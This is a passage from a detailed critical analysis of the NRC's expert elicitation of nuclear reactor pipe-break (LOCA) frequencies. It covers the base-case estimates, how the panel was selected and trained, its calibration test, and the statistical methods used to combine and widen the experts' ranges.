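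Harris had also started with a fatigue analysis, which gave frequencies of around 10⁻¹⁸, according to NRC's minutes of the meeting where the panel reviewed the base cases. Panelists suspected that the frequencies were so low because of the mechanism he had chosen, and asked him to model PWSCC. He had already tried this with equations borrowed from IGSCC, and two colleagues agreed to help him find better ones. His final Category 1 estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The two numbers may not describe exactly the same event, but adding PWSCC evidently raised the result by many orders of magnitude.

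The final number is also fairly close to the estimates from experience, but this is weak evidence that the model is right. NRC acknowledges that relatively minor changes in the inputs could move Harris's leak frequencies for the hot leg and surge line by several orders of magnitude. Harris could have tuned the inputs to match the recorded leaks, but the final version was meant to give Category 1 frequencies comparable with those from experience, so the agreement is partly built in.

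Galyean's and Lydell's estimates agree to within a factor of five in every category, but they weren't independent either. Lydell's database contained everything in Galyean's, and both used similar factors to estimate the frequencies of large breaks from those of small ones.

NRC observes that much of the disagreement already appears in Category 1, and that the estimates for larger breaks would differ less if all four analysts started from the same Category 1 frequency. The hot leg estimates provide only limited support for this. From Category 1 to Category 5, the frequency falls by a factor of 100 in Galyean's estimates, about 200 in Lydell's, 13,000 in Chapman's and 36 million in Harris's. With a common starting point, the highest and lowest Category 5 estimates would still differ by a factor of about 360,000. Part of Harris's steep decline may be due to his running the model only for Categories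 3 and 6, then using the Category 3 result for Category 4 and the Category 6 result for Category 5.

The choice of a transition break size depends on this rate of decline, which Galyean assumed and Lydell inferred mainly from cracks and small leaks. The two fracture analysts got very different answers.

### Reasons for the gaps in the other cases

Most of the other large gaps also came from differences in what the analysts modeled. For the makeup line, Harris's Category 1 frequency was 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ and Chapman's was 6.7 × 10⁻¹², nearly ten million times lower. The nozzle where this line enters the coolant pipe has a thermal sleeve, a liner that shields the hot metal from cold water. Harris assumed the sleeve had failed, as it typically had where plants found cracks, while Chapman assumed it was intact. When Harris repeated his calculation with an intact sleeve, the gap shrank to three orders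 of magnitude, and nobody fully explained the remaining difference.

PRAISE had no model of flow-accelerated corrosion, the mechanism behind the Surry rupture, so Harris could include only thermal fatigue for the feedwater line. His Category 4 frequency was below 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, more than ten billion times lower than Galyean's 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Lydell's leak frequency for this line, which was based on service experience, was probably too high because none of the 20 reported incidents behind it had leaked through the wall.

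The analysts agreed much more closely on the surge line, where all four Category 1 estimates fell between 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. Neither Harris nor Chapman modeled PWSCC there, but both codes could model thermal fatigue, which is the main threat to this pipe because of its large temperature swings.

In the recirculation case, Harris's fracture model gave the highest Category 1 frequency, 9.2 × 10⁻³, or about one break every 110 years at each plant. Galyean's estimate was 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ and Lydell's was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. Harris's estimate was probably too high for American BWRs, because if his case had been typical of them, the 710 reactor-years in the 1999 study should have produced six or seven such breaks, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 700.

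But the other two analysts used cracking rates from after 1985, when plants had adopted various remedies for IGSCC, whereas the panel's definition of the case allowed only the overlay. Galyean found that cracks had been about 60 times more frequent before 1985. Multiplying his Category 1 estimate by 60 gives about 3.2 × 10⁻³, roughly a third of Harris's figure, so the difference in definition could account for most of the gap between their estimates.

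NRC notes that the lower rates better matched conditions at BWRs by then, since most had given up the original water chemistry. The departure could still mislead a panelist who relied on the written definition. If he started from Galyean's or Lydell's figure and then reduced it to allow for modern water chemistry, he would count the same improvement twice.

In 2025, NRC reran piping cases with a newer code, xLPR. The results fell within the original range, but that range spans many orders of magnitude, so this is an easy test to pass.

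### Inspections, leak searches and repairs

The team also ran sensitivity studies, varying one assumption at a time. Panelists could use these to judge how much a remedy would help, even if they distrusted the absolute frequencies.

Lydell compared inspecting welds in the recirculation pipes for cracks with walking through the plant to look for leaks. With neither, his Category 1 frequency after 25 years was 9 × 10⁻⁵. Inspections that found 90 percent of cracks reduced it only to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Looking for leaks at each refueling outage cut the frequency by about a factor of ten, and looking every week cut it by about another factor of ten. Searching every shift instead of every week reduced it little further.

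Chapman found inspections far more valuable than Lydell did. In his model of a surge line weld, the chance of failure over 60 years was 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ without inspection. Inspections at 10, 20 and 30 years reduced it by a factor of 20, and two more at 40 and 50 years raised the factor only to 28. The difference from Lydell's result is probably due in large part to Chapman's assumption that no new cracks form during service. If every crack is present from the start, a few good inspections can find most of the dangerous ones, leaving few for later inspections to detect.

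Harris estimated that, after 40 years, a 12-inch recirculation pipe without an overlay would have about seven times the Category 1 frequency of a pipe that received one at 20 years. An earlier version of this analysis had puzzled panelists because the cumulative chance of failure kept rising after the repair, although laboratory work had shown overlays to be very effective. This was partly because PRAISE could represent the stress only as a straight line through the pipe wall. The real stress pattern is curved, and the straight line generally understated the overlay's benefit in the inner half of the wall, where these cracks start.

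Raising the normal operating stress on a recirculation weld from 12,000 to 15,000 pounds per square inch made leaks and breaks of every size about ten times more frequent. Substituting a badly embrittled steel in the hot leg raised the frequency of fatigue failures by five orders of magnitude. The panel did not expect the real weld metal to become that brittle, however.

For the makeup line, larger swings in stress caused more leaks, but the LOCA frequency was highest at lower stresses. Large swings drive a crack quickly through the wall, and operators can find the leak. Under smaller swings, the crack has time to spread around the inside of the pipe before it breaks through. A pipe that leaks more often can therefore be less likely to break, which is a problem for any method that multiplies the number of leaks by a fixed probability.

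### Nozzles, tubes and vessels

The panel also had base cases for components other than pipes. Each came from a single analysis, so panelists could not see how much another analyst's results might have differed.

Only steam generator tube ruptures could be counted directly. Between 1987 and 2002, four tube ruptures leaked more than 100 gpm, at North Anna, McGuire, Palo Verde and Indian Point. Dividing by 1,133 reactor-years gives 3.5 ruptures per 1,000 reactor-years, about half the rate in the 1999 study.

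Pete Riccardella, another panelist, used PFM for the nozzles through which control rods enter a PWR vessel, where PWSCC had recently appeared. He estimated a frequency of 1 × 10⁻³ per year for Category 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Category 2, in which the pressure ejects a whole nozzle. Category 3 required two nozzles to fail independently, so he estimated its frequency at 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the square of the Category 2 frequency. If one failure could trigger another, or if the same corrosion weakened several nozzles at once, squaring would give far too low a frequency. NRC asked the panelists to consider this possibility separately.

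Riccardella also analyzed the BWR vessel. Its Category 6 frequency rose from 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ at 25 years to 8 × 10⁻⁹ at 60 years as radiation made the steel more brittle. By then, a Category 1 failure in the irradiated part of the vessel was only about five times as likely as a Category 6 failure, because a brittle vessel that cracks is likely to break open completely.

The last case was pressurized thermal shock, in which cold water reaches a hot PWR vessel that is still under pressure. The panel could not use the total risk from an existing NRC study because much of that risk came from LOCAs, whose frequency the panel was trying to estimate. NRC kept only the events that started in other ways, such as with a stuck-open valve. The results ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ at the Oconee plant to 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ at Palisades.

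### Why panelists started from operating experience

Panelists could decide how to use the base cases. Some relied on them heavily, some looked only at the trends, and others ignored them. Most of those who used a base case started from Galyean's or Lydell's figures, especially for Category 1 breaks at 25 years.

Their main reason was that service records cover more forms of damage than the models do and reflect the loads and repairs of real plants. At least one panelist also doubted that fracture models could predict how stress corrosion cracks start or how several small cracks join into a long one, and thought the models might therefore underestimate LOCA frequencies. Others replied that the models usually assumed higher stresses than real pipes experience, which would make the estimates too high. The base cases contained errors in both directions, so neither side could assume that a fracture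 estimate was conservative.

Some panelists still used the fracture models to extend their estimates beyond 25 years, where past experience is a weaker guide. Lydell's frequencies less than doubled between 25 and 60 years in every case. Harris's Category 1 frequency for the surge line rose about thirtyfold as fatigue cracks kept growing. His recirculation frequency fell by a factor of 16 because inspectors would already have found and repaired the worst cracks.

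Some panelists also used PFM to extrapolate from the frequency of small breaks to that of large ones. NRC considered this reasonable, arguing that a model's assumptions affect the relative frequency of different break sizes less than the absolute frequency of any one size. This may be true of most of the base cases, but it is doubtful for the hot leg, where the two fracture analysts' estimates of the decline in frequency from Category 1 to Category 5 differed by a factor of almost 3,000.

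The analysts were also still revising their work when the individual interviews began, so panelists first answered from interim figures. Lydell's and Harris's figures were generally within a factor of two of their final values, although a few changed by a factor of ten or more. Some of Galyean's and Chapman's changed by about a factor of ten. NRC let the panelists update their answers, and it judged the revisions insignificant compared with the uncertainty in any single estimate and the differences between analysts.

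## How the panel was chosen, trained and questioned

In 2002, before approaching outside experts, NRC piloted the method on its own staff. They started from the frequencies in the 1999 study and estimated how much to raise or lower them for each piping system or component. They also estimated how common medium breaks were relative to small ones, and large breaks relative to medium ones. Six general questions covered topics such as hydrogen explosions and future inspection methods.

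The pilot produced interim estimates for a separate feasibility study, but it was more useful for exposing problems with the method. Participants filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer, which hurt their understanding of the questions and the quality of their answers. The 1999 frequencies were a poor starting point because nobody could tell which materials and forms of damage each one represented. Many participants found it too hard to forecast over a single 35-year period. The pilot also grouped stuck valves with cracked pipes, although the two fail in different ways.

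For the formal study, the NRC added personal interviews, replaced the 1999 frequencies with the base cases, split the future into periods of 15 and 20 years, and excluded valves and seals that fail in operation.

### Twelve people out of 55

The NRC asked its staff and industry contacts to suggest panel members and collected 55 names. It invited 25 of these people to send a résumé and rate their own expertise, then chose 12 with a range of specialties and employers. All had at least 25 years of relevant experience.

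| Panelist | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Bruce Bishop | Westinghouse, a PWR manufacturer |
| Vic Chapman | OJV Consultancy |
| Guy DeBoo | Exelon Nuclear, a plant operator |
| William Galyean | Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory |
| Karen Gott | SKI, the Swedish regulator |
| David Harris | Engineering Mechanics Technology |
| Bengt Lydell | ERIN Engineering and Research |
| Sampath Ranganath | XGEN Engineering, formerly of GE, a BWR manufacturer |
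| Peter Riccardella | Structural Integrity Associates |
| Helmut Schulz | GRS, a German reactor safety organization |
| Fredric Simonen | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory |
| Gery Wilkowski | Engineering Mechanics Corporation of Columbus |

By NRC's count, three panelists represented manufacturers and owners' groups, three had done extensive research for owners' groups and individual plants, four were mainly NRC consultants, and two came from the European regulatory community. The first six had ties to an industry that wanted a less strict rule, and low frequencies would help its case. NRC relied on organizational variety to balance such interests. This works best when the interests conflict, but NRC was also working toward a revised rule. Its account of the selection does not mention any disclosure of interests. There is no evidence that any panelist slanted an answer, but the procedure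 would not have made this easy to detect.

Seven of the twelve panelists also had a professional stake in particular methods. Galyean and Lydell had written earlier frequency studies, and Schulz was evidently the co-author of the Beliczey and Schulz formula. Harris had helped document PRAISE, Chapman and Simonen had helped document PRODIGAL, and Bishop had written a report on Westinghouse's piping reliability model. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, where the people who know a method's weaknesses are often those who built it, but it left the panel with fewer independent sources of opinion than it had members.

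A team of one elicitation specialist, six technical specialists and two recorders ran the process. Seven of the nine worked for NRC. The team wrote the questions, conducted the interviews and converted the answers into frequencies.

### Meetings, interviews and revisions

The panel first met for three days in February 2003. It agreed on a definition of a LOCA, chose the size categories, listed the possible causes of failure and received training in estimation. At a two-day meeting in June, members reviewed the base cases and the draft questions. They then had one to four months to prepare their answers at their own institutions, using a shared archive of piping drawings, weld counts, stress data and failure records.

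NRC interviewed each panelist separately for a full day, so that colleagues could not influence the answers. The interviews took place at its headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, except for Schulz's, which was by video. Most panelists had sent written answers in advance. The interviewers compared each panelist's numbers with the reasons behind them and quite often found that the two did not match. Each panelist received a list of points to resolve and had one to four months to revise. NRC was still adjusting the questions during the first several interviews, so the earliest panelists may have prepared from slightly different wording.

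NRC asked panelists to skip questions outside their expertise, and several answered for only one reactor type. It urged panelists who knew a little about a question to answer it but give wide bounds. Many panelists left some bounds blank, and the team filled these in to match the bounds the same person had given elsewhere. The panelist then had to approve them. NRC did not supply answers where panelists had said they lacked expertise.

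At a third meeting, the team presented the results for each system and explained the reasoning behind unusual answers. Panelists had often not added up their own answers, so the meeting let them see the total frequency their separate judgments implied. They could then revise their estimates once more, but only a few did. The rest may have had good reasons for their answers, or may have been reluctant to change them after months of work. NRC did not ask them to reach a consensus. A fourth meeting, by video, covered the draft report, and outside reviewers separately checked the calculations.

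### A test with known answers

The training began with common sources of bias. Panelists might go along with the group, or give answers their employers would find acceptable. A manager might underestimate the risk of a hazardous activity, although the NRC thought such wishful thinking was relatively uncommon. The training also covered mistakes in reasoning, such as giving probabilities that do not add up to one, paying too much attention to a recent dramatic accident, staying too close to a starting figure, and setting bounds too close together.

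The panelists then practiced on questions whose answers NRC already knew. For each quantity, they gave a mid value (the median), a lower bound (the 5th percentile) and an upper bound (the 95th percentile). If they judged their own uncertainty correctly, about 90 percent of the true values would fall between their bounds.

The four questions were about the health of American men. Three of them asked about arthritis, cataracts, diabetes, hearing loss, heart disease and prostate disease, so each person gave six intervals for each of those three. Members of NRC's team could also take part, and 15 to 17 people answered each question.

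| Question | Intervals | Contained the truth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men aged 65 or over in 2000 | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| Rate of each condition in men aged 65 or over in 1995 | 90 | 55 | 61% |
| Rate at ages 45–64 divided by rate at 65 or over | 96 | 69 | 72% |
| Rate under 45 divided by rate at ages 45–64 | 96 | 68 | 71% |

In total, 206 of the 299 intervals (69 percent) contained the true value. The group missed 93 times, whereas well-calibrated people would have missed about 30 times. The first question on its own is not good evidence of overconfidence, because 17 well-calibrated people would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. The other three results are harder to explain by chance, but they are weaker evidence than the number of intervals suggests, because a single disease that was much rarer than people assumed could have caused a dozen misses.

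NRC noted that the results match the well-established finding that people set their bounds too close together. It later widened the ranges of its most confident panelists. The exercise could not show how overconfident the panelists were about pipes. They knew far more about pipes than about cataracts, which might have helped. But they had never had large breaks to check their predictions against, so they could not learn from their errors.

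NRC also cited the exercise to support its premise that the panel as a whole had no significant systematic bias. The exercise is weak evidence for this, especially where a panelist's interests might affect an estimate, because no panelist's employer stood to gain from a low estimate of heart disease.

### Are ratios easier to judge?

NRC asked for ratios to the base cases because it assumed that people judge ratios more accurately than absolute frequencies. The exercise gave some support for this. The pooled intervals for the two ratio questions contained the true value 71 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the disease rates.

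This is weak support. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. They were not independent, because the same few people each gave six intervals for the same six diseases, so chance is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests. The ratio questions also came last, when participants had had some practice. They may also have been easier, because most of these conditions are less common in younger men, so the ratio is probably between zero and one.

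Someone who knows little can still be right nearly every time by giving a range from almost nothing to a million, so the share of intervals that contain the truth also doesn't measure accuracy. The best result was on the number of older men, an absolute quantity. NRC attributed this to participants' relatively good understanding of population figures. If so, familiarity with the subject may matter more than whether the question asks for a ratio.

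A better argument for ratios is that they suit what these experts know. A fracture specialist can compare the stresses, materials and crack records of two pipes, but has no experience of how often either breaks completely. But a ratio has to be multiplied by a frequency, and any error in that frequency carries over into the result.

### Dividing the problem into parts

The panel first separated pipes from other components, then divided the pipes into systems. Its lists had 13 entries for BWRs and 14 for PWRs. For each system, the panel recorded the factors that could affect a break under five headings: geometry, loading, materials, aging mechanisms, and maintenance and mitigation. For the surge line, for example, the entries included stainless steel under materials and, under loading, the stress from layers of hotter and colder water. The list of aging mechanisms also had an entry for unanticipated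 ones, which reminded panelists to allow for them but gave them no data for doing so.

Components other than pipes fail in more varied ways, so the panel described specific scenarios for them. In one, workers tighten the bolts on the vessel head incorrectly after refueling, and neither the bolt tests nor the first pressurization reveals the mistake.

Panelists could then work from the top down or from the bottom up. Those who worked from the top down compared whole systems with a base case, much as the 1999 study had divided up the operating record. Those who worked from the bottom up considered particular combinations of material, load, damage and maintenance within a system, and added up the important ones. The bottom-up approach is closer to fracture mechanics and to the Barsebäck-1 study.

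NRC gives an example of the bottom-up method for a BWR recirculation pipe. The base case has a weld overlay, and the panelist wants the frequency for a pipe that relies on hydrogen-treated water instead. He thinks both remedies slow the cracks about equally, but the overlay also doubles the stress needed to break the pipe. Loads large enough to break the pipe without an overlay are ten times as common as loads large enough to break it with one. He therefore multiplies the base-case frequency by ten for every break size.

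Some panelists answered both sets of questions and adjusted their answers until both sets matched their expectations. This made their answers more consistent, but the two methods were no longer independent checks on each other. Others devised their own methods, and no two panelists worked in exactly the same way. A few gave absolute frequencies, which NRC converted into ratios.

### One question worked through

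NRC's top-down example is the residual heat removal system of a PWR, which cools the reactor after shutdown. The panelist compares this system with the hot leg base case and gives a mid value for the ratio in each LOCA category. NRC gives no frequencies for the example. The last column below shows the frequencies the ratios would imply with Galyean's hot leg figures at 25 years.

| LOCA category | Ratio to hot leg | Implied frequency per reactor-year |
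|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The ratios fall because the panelist attributes most of the system's past cracks and leaks to vibration and similar mechanical loads, which he expects to cause small breaks rather than complete ones. The last ratio is zero because these pipes are too small for a Category 6 break. He also considers the number of welds and the loads on them.

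An interviewer might have caught a flaw in the example. The panelist chooses the hot leg because he thinks PWSCC is the most likely cause of a break in the system, but then bases his ratios on failures that mostly had a different cause.

He must also give bounds. NRC's example has none, so suppose that for Category 1 he chooses a lower bound of 20 and an upper bound of 500. With Galyean's figure, the frequency runs from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. For Category 5, where there is less evidence, he might choose 0.25 and 100, which gives a range of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. These ranges reflect only his uncertainty about the ratio, so if he treats the base-case frequency as exact, they understate his uncertainty about the frequency of a break.

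The choice of base case can matter far more than the ratio. If the panelist had used Harris's hot leg figures with the same ratios, his Category 5 frequency would have been about 1.7 million times lower. The base case also strongly affects how quickly the frequency falls as breaks get larger. In the table, the frequency falls by a factor of 2,000 from Category 1 to Category 5. The panelist's ratios account for a factor of 20, and the other factor of 100 comes from Galyean's assumed decline.

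Most systems had no base case of their own, so the panel also defined reference cases for them. These were fully specified conditions without a calculated frequency. A panelist who used one had to estimate how the reference case compared with a base case and then how the condition of interest compared with the reference case, and the extra step could introduce more error.

The design also made one of the biases covered in the training more likely. NRC asked panelists to start from a base case, after warning them that people who do so may not move far enough away from it. Panelists could choose among several base cases, reject them all or build their own, and they had to explain their answers. These safeguards probably helped, but the men's health exercise did not test them because it gave participants no starting figures.

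### Safety culture

Panelists repeatedly raised the possibility that poor management or weak regulation could make breaks more likely. They discussed deregulation, cost pressures, human error, and the loss of knowledge as experienced workers retired. None of them specialized in how organizations affect safety, but the NRC asked for their views because all had seen these effects during their careers.

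Each panelist was asked to compare the future safety culture with the existing one and to estimate how any change would affect LOCA frequencies. They gave one ratio for the next 15 years and another for the 20 years after that, first for the companies that run the plants and then for the regulator. They also judged how closely the two were linked and whether the effect depended on break size.

The panelists generally expected little change and thought the two cultures were closely linked. Many believed that a poor safety culture could greatly raise the LOCA frequency at a particular plant, but they expected NRC to step in. NRC therefore made no adjustment, reasoning that problems at individual plants would not affect the fleet average, and the panel endorsed this decision.

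That reasoning depends heavily on the regulator finding bad plants early. If two plants out of a hundred had a LOCA frequency a hundred times that of the other 98, the fleet average would be almost three times the normal frequency. The service data include such plants only as often as they occurred in the past.

The panel also treated safety culture as largely independent of aging, which simplified the questions. But one of its own examples was a failure to recognize obvious signs of damage during an inspection. Such a mistake matters most when a pipe is already cracking, so the two factors could multiply each other's effects.

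### Changes in NRC's later guidance

In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to write guidance that would make the agency's use of expert judgment more consistent. The staff issued a white paper in 2016 and, in November 2024, a full report titled *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255). Much of the report comes from a procedure for estimating earthquake hazards.

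The guidance keeps many features of the LOCA study, including a varied panel, shared data, training and written reasons. It is stricter about conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose any conflict, even an apparent one, before selection and must speak for themselves instead of their employers.

The largest change is in how experts give their judgments. The LOCA panelists discussed the evidence together but gave their numbers in private. NRC now recommends workshops in which experts challenge one another's interpretations and defend their own before the team combines their judgments. This can expose a weak argument or a misunderstood question earlier, but it also gives a forceful member more opportunity to sway the others. NRC therefore calls for a facilitator and tells experts to keep their own views.

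In the LOCA study, NRC wanted a group estimate that represented a type of consensus, with a separate measure of disagreement. The aim now is to represent the "center, body, and range" of views in the whole technical community. Reviewers also now follow the project from the beginning, when they can still correct the choice of experts or the wording of a question, whereas the LOCA study's outside reviewers began with a draft report.

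Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) describe a trial of the new procedure in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*. They asked six unpaid experts, four from NRC and two from industry, how to estimate whether a plant's operators would have enough time to carry out a task. In a two-and-a-half-hour video workshop, each expert had about four minutes per question to speak without interruption. After discussion, the experts could change their answers, but they made only minor changes.

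Coles and colleagues concluded that the structure helped reduce bias, but they didn't compare it with a less structured workshop. They also left out piloting and reviewers, and the only training was a brief introduction. More importantly, the experts gave no numerical estimates, so the trial provides little evidence about whether open discussion would improve judgments of very rare events. An earlier project that NRC used to develop the guidance is closer to the LOCA problem, because its experts had to estimate probabilities below 1 in 100,000.

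Two prominent specialists commented on the trial's questions by email, partly because the organizers feared that their reputations would influence the others. One warned that people who start with a single value tend to treat it as the mean, and advised starting with the minimum and maximum. A LOCA panelist could have followed this advice by choosing the lowest and highest plausible ratios before the mid value, but would still have had to multiply the ratios by a single base-case frequency.

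## From one expert's answers to a frequency distribution

NRC converted each panelist's ratios and bounds into total frequencies, using the same spreadsheet layout for everyone. It processed each panelist's answers separately and combined the results only at the end, because panelists had skipped different questions and divided the plant in different ways. For each reactor type, LOCA category and date, the calculation gave the panelist's median, mean, 5th percentile and 95th percentile.

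### A curve through three numbers

Each answer has a mid value M (the median), a lower bound L (the 5th percentile) and an upper bound U (the 95th). An ordinary lognormal curve can pass through all three only if U is as many times larger than M as M is than L, and many answers were lopsided. NRC therefore used a split lognormal, which joins the lower half of one lognormal to the upper half of another at the median:

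- below the median, σ_L = ln(M/L) / 1.645
- above the median, σ_U = ln(U/M) / 1.645

Suppose a panelist compares some piping system with the hot leg base case and gives a Category 5 ratio of 5, with bounds of 0.5 and 20. The upper error factor is 20/5, or 4, and the lower error factor is 5/0.5, or 10. The corresponding sigmas are 0.84 and 1.40, so on a log scale the curve extends further below 5 than above it.

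NRC chose the lognormal because the panelists were asked for ratios. It did not test whether another shape would change the percentiles, since it expected any change to be much smaller than the disagreement between panelists. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, recommended trying others, including the Weibull and gamma distributions. NRC's expectation is reasonable for the percentiles, because any curve must pass through the panelist's three numbers. That reasoning does not apply to the mean, which depends on the part of the curve above the upper bound, and no panelist described that part.

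### Where to cut the tail

Some panelists gave upper error factors as large as 1,000 for Category 6 breaks. The mean of a full lognormal that wide is 6,747 times its median, nearly seven times the panelist's own upper bound. To limit this, NRC cut each curve at its 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations above the center, and placed the remaining 0.1 percent of the probability at the cut. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the mean is M times the sum of three terms:

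- e^(σ_L²/2) × Φ(−σ_L), for the half below the median
- e^(σ_U²/2) × [Φ(3.09 − σ_U) − Φ(−σ_U)], for the part between the median and the cut
- 0.001 × e^(3.09σ_U), for the probability at the cut

With an upper error factor of 1,000, this cut reduces the mean to about 1,330 times the median, which is a fifth of the uncut value but still above the panelist's upper bound. Cutting at the 98th percentile would have lowered the mean by a further factor of 5.5, and the panelists said nothing that favors one cut over the other. NRC wanted a mean that erred somewhat on the high side without depending mostly on the extreme tail. It ruled out a cut just above the 95th percentile because it would have made the panelists' upper bounds absolute limits.

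The choice makes little difference for most answers. With an error factor of 10, the 99.9th-percentile cut lowers the mean by less than 2 percent. For error factors below about 120, the alternatives that NRC considered reasonable change the mean by less than a factor of two. Error factors above 50 were uncommon, but nearly all were for Categories 5 and 6, the sizes that matter most for relaxing the rule. NRC used the cut only to calculate means and did not change the percentiles.

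Popova and Morton (2012) faced the same problem in *Uncertainty modeling of LOCA frequencies and break size distributions for the STP*, when they needed full curves for a study of the South Texas plant. They fitted a bounded Johnson distribution, which has a fixed maximum, to the percentiles NRC had published for PWRs. The fitted curves matched every percentile to within 2 percent, but their means were 9 to 50 percent lower than the published means. The difference was largest for Category 5, where the fitted maximum is only about three times the 95th percentile.

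The shape of the tail may not explain the whole difference. The published means are averages of the individual panelists' means, calculated separately from the percentiles. When NRC used its own truncated curve to recalculate means from the group's percentiles, the results were also lower than the published means, though by less than 35 percent for PWRs.

### Multiplying a ratio by a base case

The base-case frequency needs a distribution too. NRC generally set its bounds at three times and one third of the stated value, based on the uncertainty in operating experience, and panelists could change this. It then treated the base case and the ratio as independent. The median of the product is the product of the two medians, and the error factors combine through the squares of their logarithms:

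ln(EF) = √[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)²]

The NRC applied this formula separately to the upper and lower halves of the two curves. This is a convenient approximation for split lognormals.

If the panelist with the ratio of 5 uses Galyean's hot leg frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, his median is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. The upper error factors of 4 and 3 combine to about 5.9, less than their product of 12, because two independent quantities are unlikely to both be near their upper bounds. His 95th percentile is therefore about 4.4 × 10⁻⁸. His lower error factors of 10 and 3, combined the same way, give a 5th percentile of about 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because the two quantities are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

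A factor of three allows for little uncertainty in the base case. It covers the difference between Galyean's and Lydell's Category 5 estimates for the hot leg, but not Harris's far lower estimate. A panelist who started from Galyean's figure and accepted the standard bounds gave almost no weight to the possibility that Harris's fracture calculation was right.

### Adding up the systems

Panelists had to assess only the systems and components they thought together produced at least 80 percent of the frequency, so NRC scaled their totals up. If a panelist believed his chosen pipes accounted for 85 percent of pipe breaks, NRC multiplied their combined frequency by 1/0.85, or 1.18. This factor had its own bounds, but they were so narrow that it was nearly constant.

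Means simply add. Percentiles do not, unless the analyst assumes something about how the contributions vary together. NRC assumed perfect rank correlation, under which every contribution sits at the same percentile of its own distribution at once. If one system's true frequency is at its 95th percentile, so is every other system's, and each percentile of the total is the sum of the same percentiles of the parts:

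95th percentile of total = sum of the 95th percentiles

The alternative at the other extreme is independence, where a high frequency in one system gives no information about the next. Take two systems, each with a median of 1 in a million per year and an error factor of 10. Their total, per million years, is:

| Assumption | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
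| Perfect rank correlation | 0.2 | 2 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Independence | about 0.5 | about 2.8 | 5.2 | about 17.5 |

Independence raises the low end of the total because the total is very small only when both systems are near the bottom of their ranges. It lowers the high end in this example because both are seldom near the top at once. It does not change the mean.

NRC justified its choice by noting that one form of damage tends to affect many systems. If PWSCC turns out to be worse than a panelist expects, it will probably be worse in every pipe made of the susceptible alloy. The method also creates correlation, because a panelist who scales several systems from one base case carries any error in that base case into all of them. Independence is therefore unlikely, though the correlation is probably not perfect either.

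### Ten Monte Carlo trials

No simple formula gives the percentiles of a sum of independent contributions, so NRC tested the independence assumption by simulation. It picked ten sets of real answers from different panelists, each with 2 to 14 contributions, and deliberately included some very wide and skewed distributions. For each set, it drew 10,000 values of every contribution and added them across contributions, first matching values by rank and then combining them at random.

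The rank-ordered runs tested the shortcut formulas. The formulas' 5th and 95th percentiles were within 10 percent of the simulated values in all ten trials. Eight of the ten medians were also within 10 percent, and the formulas overstated the other two by about 20 and 30 percent.

Correlation made more difference, mostly at the low end. Assuming perfect rank correlation instead of independence lowered the 5th percentile by up to nearly two orders of magnitude. The median usually changed by less than a factor of two, but in one trial it changed by more than a factor of ten. The 95th percentile also generally stayed within a factor of two and was usually higher with perfect correlation.

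Perfect correlation is not always the conservative assumption. In two trials it gave a lower 95th percentile than independence did. Suppose eight identical contributions each have an error factor of 300, similar to one of these trials. Under perfect correlation, the 95th percentile of the total is 8 × 300, or 2,400 times the median of a single contribution. Under independence, there are eight separate chances of an extreme value, so the largest contribution alone has a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 5,600 times that median. NRC kept perfect correlation because the choice had no effect on the mean and usually only a small effect on the 95th percentile, which are the two numbers most applications need.

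### Widening the panelists' ranges

These calculations assume that the panelists' bounds are accurate. NRC cites research in which ranges that people gave as 90 percent intervals contained the truth only 30 to 70 percent of the time, and the panel's own training exercise also suggested overconfidence. NRC therefore tried several corrections, all of which widen the ranges without changing the medians.

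The direct approach is to reinterpret the bounds. If a panelist's 90 percent interval really has a 50 percent chance of containing the truth, his upper bound is a 75th percentile instead of a 95th. The corrected error factor is then

new error factor = (old error factor)^(1.645/k)

where k is the number of standard deviations between the median and the percentile that the upper bound is now taken to be. It equals 0.674 for 50 percent coverage, 0.842 for 60 percent and 1.282 for 80 percent. An error factor of 10 becomes about 275, 90 or 19. NRC tested two "blanket" corrections, which treat everyone alike, and three "targeted" ones, which are gentler on the four panelists who had already given the widest ranges:

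| Correction | Assumed coverage, four widest panelists | Assumed coverage, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Blanket 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Targeted 1 | 90% (no change) | 50% |
| Targeted 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Targeted 3 | 90% (no change) | 60% |

Widening the distribution raises the mean faster than the 95th percentile. Increasing the error factor from 10 to 275 raises the 95th percentile 27-fold and the mean about 63-fold, even with the tail cut off. Blanket 1 pushed some panelists' means above their 95th percentiles. For Category 3 breaks in PWRs, it gave six of the nine panelists means above 1 in 1,000 per year, three of which were above 1 in 100. At 1 in 100 per year, the PWR record in the 1999 study would have included more than 30 such breaks, but it had none.

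NRC rejected the two blanket corrections and the first two targeted ones because they contradicted operating experience and the base cases. This is a good argument against a very large correction for the smaller categories. The argument is much weaker for Categories 5 and 6, where operating experience could not rule out even a large error.

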